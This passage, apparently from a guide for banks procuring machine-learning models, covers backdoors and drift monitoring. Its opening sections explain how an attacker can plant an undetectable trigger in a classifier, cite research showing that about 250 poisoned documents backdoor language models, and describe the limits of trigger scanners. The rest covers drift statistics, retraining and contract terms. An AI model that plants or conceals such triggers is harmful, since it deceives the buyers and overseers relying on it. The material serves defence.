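The first applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as most of internet security already does. The attacker adds a check to an honest model. If part of the input is a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, so no one who can only query the model can tell them apart in a realistic amount of time. A person who can read the model's code or weights might notice the added check.

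The second result holds even against someone who has all the weights and all the training data. The attacker trains the model correctly on unaltered data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. The proof covers a few specific training methods, mainly random Fourier features, and assumes that a mathematical problem related to those behind new encryption standards is hard to solve. It doesn't cover the decision trees common in fraud detection, but nobody has shown that the same attack is impossible for them.

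Malware scanners are more exposed to the first construction than models that check card payments. The construction needs room for a signature of a few hundred bits. A computer file has plenty of room, but the amount and time of a payment together hold about 33 bits, so the signature is hard to fit into a single payment. This gives a bank little protection, because the crude trigger at 03:12:45 would also pass the bank's tests.

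### What detectors can find

Research on triggers in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger that made models produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Neither a summary of the training data nor an attestation of its overall make-up would reveal such a small share.

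Detection has improved too. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then searches them for strings that change the model's behaviour in ways characteristic of a backdoor. It needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

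This kind of scanner can find triggers planted by ordinary methods, which most real attackers would probably use. It can't certify that a model is clean, because the 2022 theorems allow for triggers that every efficient scanner will miss. The bank therefore learns much less from a scan that finds no trigger than from one that finds a trigger. The bank can't run this kind of scan on a supplier's scoring service, which returns only outputs.

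A buyer can sometimes disarm a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this with a self-corrector like Talwar's. It relies on the model's answers to random inputs, which almost never contain the trigger. Like Talwar's, it needs a known rule behind the correct labels, so it doesn't help with fraud.

A bank can instead limit the damage a trigger could do. If every payment above €500 must also pass a few simple rules the bank wrote itself, or a model from an unrelated supplier, someone who knows the secret pattern can steal only small amounts at a time. Each theft will produce a complaint, so the bank may notice that the missed frauds have something odd in common.

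## Monitoring and contract terms after adoption

A bank that accepts a fraud model in January has tested it on payments from the previous autumn. A year later, its customers may shop differently, fraudsters will have had months to learn what the model misses, and the supplier may have replaced the model with a newer version. That test covers none of these changes, so the bank needs to keep evaluating the model for as long as it uses it, as SR 26-2 recommends.

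The bank sees the inputs and scores immediately, and its investigators find out within days which flagged payments were fraudulent. It learns the model's recall last, because that depends on customers' complaints about the frauds the model missed.

### The population stability index

Many organisations start by watching the inputs. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, describes the population stability index (PSI) as the dominant tool in industry. The bank sorts payments into kinds and compares each kind's share now with its share during the trial. If p_j is the old share of kind j and q_j the new one, then:

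PSI = the sum, over all kinds j, of (q_j − p_j) × ln(q_j / p_j)

For example:

| Kind of payment | Share during the trial | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 80% | 55% | 0.094 |
| One-off remote purchase | 15% | 35% | 0.169 |
| Small monthly charge | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.298 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a significant change that requires action. By this rule, the bank in the table should act even if recall and the false-positive rate haven't changed, as would be the case if the cause is Christmas shopping and the model is equally accurate on all three kinds.

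The index can also miss a large drop in recall. Suppose the mix of payments stays as it was during the trial, and the model catches 270 of the 300 frauds in two million payments. A gang then adds 300 frauds that look like small monthly charges, and the model misses them all. Recall falls from 90% to 45%, but small monthly charges rise only from 5% of payments to 5.014%, giving a PSI of 0.0000004. An index of the model's scores would hardly move either, because the new frauds get the same scores as ordinary charges.

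Changing the cut-off doesn't solve this. Ba points out that the usual cut-offs have no statistical justification, because how much PSI varies by chance depends on the sample sizes and the number of kinds. If nothing has changed, PSI × nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the sample sizes and r is the number of kinds. For three kinds, two samples of two million payments and a 5% false-alarm rate, this gives a cut-off of about 0.000006. A rise in monthly charges from 5% to 5.06% of payments would exceed it, but the gang's 300 frauds would not.

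The usual cut-offs produce constant false alarms when samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew daily batches at random from one set of census records, so there was no drift. With a cut-off of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when each batch had 50 records and on 29 days when it had 100. With 200 records, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days. This is a small study of one dataset, but it suggests that a hospital with 50 admissions a day shouldn't calculate the index daily.

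The index is still useful for finding broken data feeds and new kinds of business, but the bank needs labels to learn whether the model is making more mistakes.

### Testing for a rise in errors

A bank could test every month whether recall has fallen, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Over a year of independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that the bank can check as often as it likes. It has three steps:

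1. From the labelled cases in the original test, calculate an upper confidence limit for the model's error rate at that time.
2. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence limit for the current error rate. The method for calculating this limit makes it valid at every moment at once, not just at one date chosen beforehand.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance that the bank has chosen.

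If the error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, for example 5%, so harmless changes are unlikely to set it off. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered pictures of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the picture consistently raised the error rate enough to set off the alarm, although a person would arguably consider this the mildest change. The test can also be used when labels arrive late or in batches.

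A simple bet shows why constant checking can be safe. The bank starts with an imaginary €1. Each time it confirms a fraud, it doubles the money if the model missed the fraud and multiplies it by 8/9 if the model caught it. If the model misses 10% of frauds, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet gains nothing on average, and the chance that the money ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20. If the model misses 20%, the money tends to grow and reaches €20 after about 75 frauds. (The bank should count each fraud ring only once.)

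If the model works well for a year before recall falls, the money will have shrunk to almost nothing and will take many months to recover. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does, which makes the average time to a false alarm at least 1/δ cases. To guarantee an average of at least 1,800 frauds between false alarms (three years at 50 frauds a month), the bank would have to wait until one of its bets reached €1,800. After a fall in recall to 80%, this would take about 175 frauds, or three and a half months.

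All such monitors raise more false alarms when they are set to detect changes sooner. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small deviations until their total passes a threshold, on clinical risk models. The monitor was used to detect a growing gap in performance between patients with different kinds of insurance. At one setting, it detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. In one group of patients, a higher threshold eliminated the false alarms but lengthened the delay. The study recommends no default threshold and advises users to decide first how many false alarms they can accept.

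### How long a fall in recall goes unnoticed

A simpler rule gives faster warnings, though without the same guarantee. Suppose the bank has 50 confirmed frauds a month, and customers take 60 days to report the ones the model missed. The bank raises an alarm whenever the model misses at least 10 of a month's 50 frauds. At 90% recall, the model misses five a month on average, and chance alone produces 10 or more misses in about 2.5% of months, or about once every three and a half years. The table shows what happens when recall falls and stays down.

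| Recall falls from 90% to | Chance of an alarm for each month's frauds | Average months of frauds needed | Average delay including the 60 days | Extra frauds missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 21% | 4.8 | 6.8 months | 17 |
| 80% | 56% | 1.8 | 3.8 months | 19 |
| 70% | 96% | 1.0 | 3.0 months | 30 |

Noticing a fall to 80% therefore takes nearly four months on average, with about a 9% chance of taking more than five. Waiting for complaints accounts for over half of the average delay, so a more sensitive statistical test could remove only part of it.

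The results for flagged payments arrive sooner but are hard to interpret. The number of frauds the bank catches would fall from about 45 a month to 40, but the number of attempted frauds normally varies by more than that.

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged payments avoids the wait for complaints and finds frauds that no customer reports. The usefulness of this review depends on the base rate. If 5% of cases are positive, 1,000 random unflagged cases contain about five missed positives when recall is 90% and about 10 when it is 80%. The reviewer can then apply much the same alarm rule without the 60-day wait, and would notice the fall in recall in about two months instead of four.

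Random review finds very little missed card fraud. At the European fraud rate of 0.015% and 80% recall, 1,000 unflagged payments contain about 0.03 missed frauds. The bank would have to review about 33,000 unflagged payments to find one, which would take about 5,500 hours at ten minutes each. It does better to review mainly payments just below the threshold and payments in groups that have recently grown. It can identify those groups from unlabelled data.

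### When to retrain

An alarm shows that something has changed, but retraining may not be the remedy. *What Changed?* (2026) tested drift detectors on artificial data with pure covariate shift. Detectors that monitor errors raised alarms even after the researchers had adjusted them to give no false alarms on unchanging data. Someone who retrained after every alarm would have done so even though the old labels were still right.

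Recent malware research compares retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining only when a detector finds drift. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families. They put each family's apps in date order and divided them into batches of 50. The task was to distinguish one family from another. For the neural network, the results were:

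| Retraining | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| At every batch | 96.7% | None |
| When outliers became more or less common | 94.9% | About 65% |
| When the apps clustered differently | 94.8% | About 58% |
| When a statistical test found a difference | 93.8% | About 69% |

Retraining only after drift was therefore slightly less accurate than the fixed schedule but took much less work. However, the fixed schedule meant retraining at every batch, which is the most work any schedule could require. Retraining at every third batch would also have saved about two thirds of the work, but the study doesn't report how accurate that would have been. It therefore doesn't show that retraining when the detectors found drift was better than retraining equally often at regular intervals.

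The accuracy figures are also optimistic because the researchers tuned the models on the test apps. They acknowledge this and call the results an upper bound. The task included no harmless apps, so the study can't show how retraining affects false alarms.

Drift signals can be poor predictors of lost accuracy. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained decision trees on successive two-month periods of EMBER2024, measured how much the trees' rules changed, and checked whether larger changes correlated with changes in accuracy in the next period. When the trees separated one malware family from harmless files, one measure had a correlation of 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another. The signals were more consistent when the trees separated two malware families, with an average correlation of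 about 0.42 for the best measure. The researchers suggest that harmless files, which change less, can mask changes in a family. A buyer's detector has to separate malware from harmless files, so the less consistent results are the relevant ones.

Labels are often the largest cost of retraining. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a malware analyst can review about 80 files a day. At that rate, one analyst would need 250 working days to label 20,000 new files. Labelling fewer files can make the detector worse. When an existing method was given labels for only part of its training data, its score on later malware (area under time of PR AUC) fell from 0.795 to 0.613 on a Windows collection and from 0.879 to 0.780 on an Android one. The method proposed in *SEED*, which makes more use of unlabelled files, scored 0.810 and 0.855 with partial labels.

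Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, combined two ways to reduce manual labelling. Analysts first label a few files that are expected to improve the detector most, such as those it classifies with the least confidence. After retraining on these, the detector labels the files it classifies with the most confidence, and the researchers train it again on the enlarged set. On both Windows and Android, this cut manual labelling by up to 90% while detecting malware about as well as a detector trained with full labelling. A 90% cut would reduce the work in the example above from 250 days to 25.

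But if a fraud model labels frauds that look like subscriptions as genuine with high confidence, it will then train on those wrong labels. A bank that relies on this method should keep sending a few high-confidence cases to investigators.

### Updates from the supplier

When a supplier retrains its model, the update may restore lost recall, but the bank's acceptance test covered only the old version. At 50 frauds a month, a new test takes four months, because the bank needs two months to collect 100 frauds and another two for the last complaints to arrive. If the supplier updates its model every three months, the bank will never finish testing one version before the next replaces it.

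The bank can ask for version pinning, which keeps it on a fixed version of the model until it agrees to change. The supplier should announce each update and say what changed, including the dates of any new training data. Every score should include the model's version number, so that the bank doesn't mix two models' results when it calculates recall.

The bank can then test an update in stages. It should keep a regression set, a collection of labelled past payments on which it runs every new version. Suppose the old version catches 270 of 300 frauds in the set and the new one catches 275. The new version may have caught 20 frauds that the old one missed, but missed 15 that the old one caught. If those 15 all used one method, fraudsters who still use that method will now get through. The bank should compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate, as it would when comparing two suppliers.

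A regression set takes minutes to run, but it covers only old fraud. The bank should add recent cases and withhold the labels from the supplier. If the bank also gives the supplier recent frauds for retraining, it has to reserve some others for the regression set. When an update passes, the bank can repeat the acceptance test by running the new version alongside the old one without acting on its output.

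While the bank tests a new version, the pinned version becomes more outdated and fraudsters keep learning what it misses. For an urgent repair, the bank might run only the regression set, install the update immediately, and keep the old version ready to restore if false alarms jump. Antivirus products change so often that testing every update is impractical, so their buyers have to rely more on the supplier's release tests and on continuous monitoring.

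### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medical software. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before significantly changing an authorised device, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

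The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), asks for three parts. Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might contain:

1. **A description of the modifications.** The company will retrain the model on images from new makes of scanner. The software will still look only for bleeding.
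2. **A modification protocol.** This says how the company will collect data, retrain, test and release each version. The company might promise to use 1,000 new scans from five hospitals, none of which it used for training, and to release the new version only if recall is at least 92% and the false-positive rate is no higher than before. It also says how the company will inform users and monitor the result.
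3. **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, such as a gain on new scanners at the expense of old ones, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release versions that follow it without a new submission. If a version's recall is only 91%, the company can't release it under the plan. Extending the software to detect strokes as well is outside the plan and would need its own review.

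This allows the model to change while the pass mark stays fixed. But the FDA approves the plan, not each retrained model, and the five test hospitals may be quite different from the one that uses the software. The plan also doesn't by itself give a hospital the right to refuse an update, so a hospital that wants to test each version on its own patients needs that right in its contract. A bank can use the FDA's three parts in a contract annex and add its own regression set to the tests.

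### What to put in the contract

Some contract terms give the buyer evidence, and others move part of the loss to the supplier. For the bank, they might look like this:

| Term | Example | What the bank gains |
|---|---|---|
| Performance floor | Recall of at least 85% in each quarter, with a false-positive rate no higher than 1.2%, measured on the bank's own outcomes | A refund, free repair or the right to leave |
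| Version control | 60 days' notice of planned updates, and no change without consent | Time to test |
| Past versions | The last three versions stay available for a year | A way back from a bad update |
| Incident notice | The supplier reports a successful evasion or faulty release at any customer within 72 hours | A warning months before its own complaints arrive |
| Audit | The bank or an independent auditor may inspect test records and version logs | A check on the supplier's documents |
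| Exit | Six months of continued service after notice, and the bank keeps its scores and labels | Time to test and install a replacement |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, already requires some of these terms in contracts for outside technology services. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include precise performance targets, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, rights of access and audit, and an exit plan with a transition period. The Act doesn't require these targets to cover recall, so a supplier that promises only 99.9% uptime could meet its targets while its model misses half of all fraud.

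The EU's model contractual clauses for public purchases of AI, updated in 2025, address the model more directly. The version for high-risk systems has space for the parties to state the required accuracy, requires the supplier to take corrective action when the system doesn't conform, and provides for audits. The clauses are optional for public bodies, and private buyers can copy them. In the United States, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies to plan for regular performance monitoring and for moving their data and models elsewhere. It also covers notice before a supplier adds new AI features.

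A performance floor has to allow for chance. If the floor is 85% and there are 50 frauds a month, a model with a true recall of 90% will miss it in about 12% of months, by the binomial rule from the acceptance test. A monthly floor would therefore penalise a good supplier at least once in most years. With a quarterly floor and 150 frauds a quarter, the same model will miss it in under 3% of quarters, while a model whose true recall has fallen to 80% will miss it in about 94%.

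The bank could hold back part of each year's fee until the complaints have arrived, so that the supplier still has money at stake after the acceptance test. But the withheld money will usually cover only a small part of the loss from missed fraud, so the bank should also be able to end the contract.

### Why suppliers resist guarantees

Suppliers object that they can't guarantee results on data they don't control. The bank chooses its customers, maintains the data feed and often sets the threshold, and neither party controls the fraudsters. The bank also decides which payments count as fraud, so a refund for low recall would give it a reason to label doubtful payments as fraud. A supplier that accepted all this risk would in effect be insuring the bank, and would charge more for doing so.

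These objections are reasonable, but they support dividing the risk rather than leaving all of it with the bank. The contract can exclude broken feeds, changes of threshold and purchases of other businesses. An independent reviewer can check a sample of disputed labels. If the installed model still gives the old payments in the regression set exactly the same scores, the model hasn't changed, and the cause must be the new data or new kinds of fraud.

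The risk of new fraud is the hardest to assign, because the supplier can argue that a clever new method would have beaten any model. The contract could therefore set the performance floor relative to a simple model that the bank retrains every quarter, so that the supplier pays only if its product does worse than the simple model on the same payments. This protects the supplier when all fraud becomes harder to detect. But fraudsters adapt to the model in use, so the simple model may look better than it would if the bank relied on it. The supplier could reasonably ask for an allowance for this, but the bank has no precise way to calculate it.

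Suppliers also have practical reasons to resist other terms. Every old version they keep running costs money, and an old version may contain a weakness that fraudsters already know. An auditor may see trade secrets or other customers' data. A time limit on old versions and an independent auditor bound to secrecy would meet most of these concerns. A small bank may still have to accept the supplier's standard contract. If so, it should press first for version numbers and notice of updates, which cost the supplier little and which the bank needs to interpret its own monitoring.
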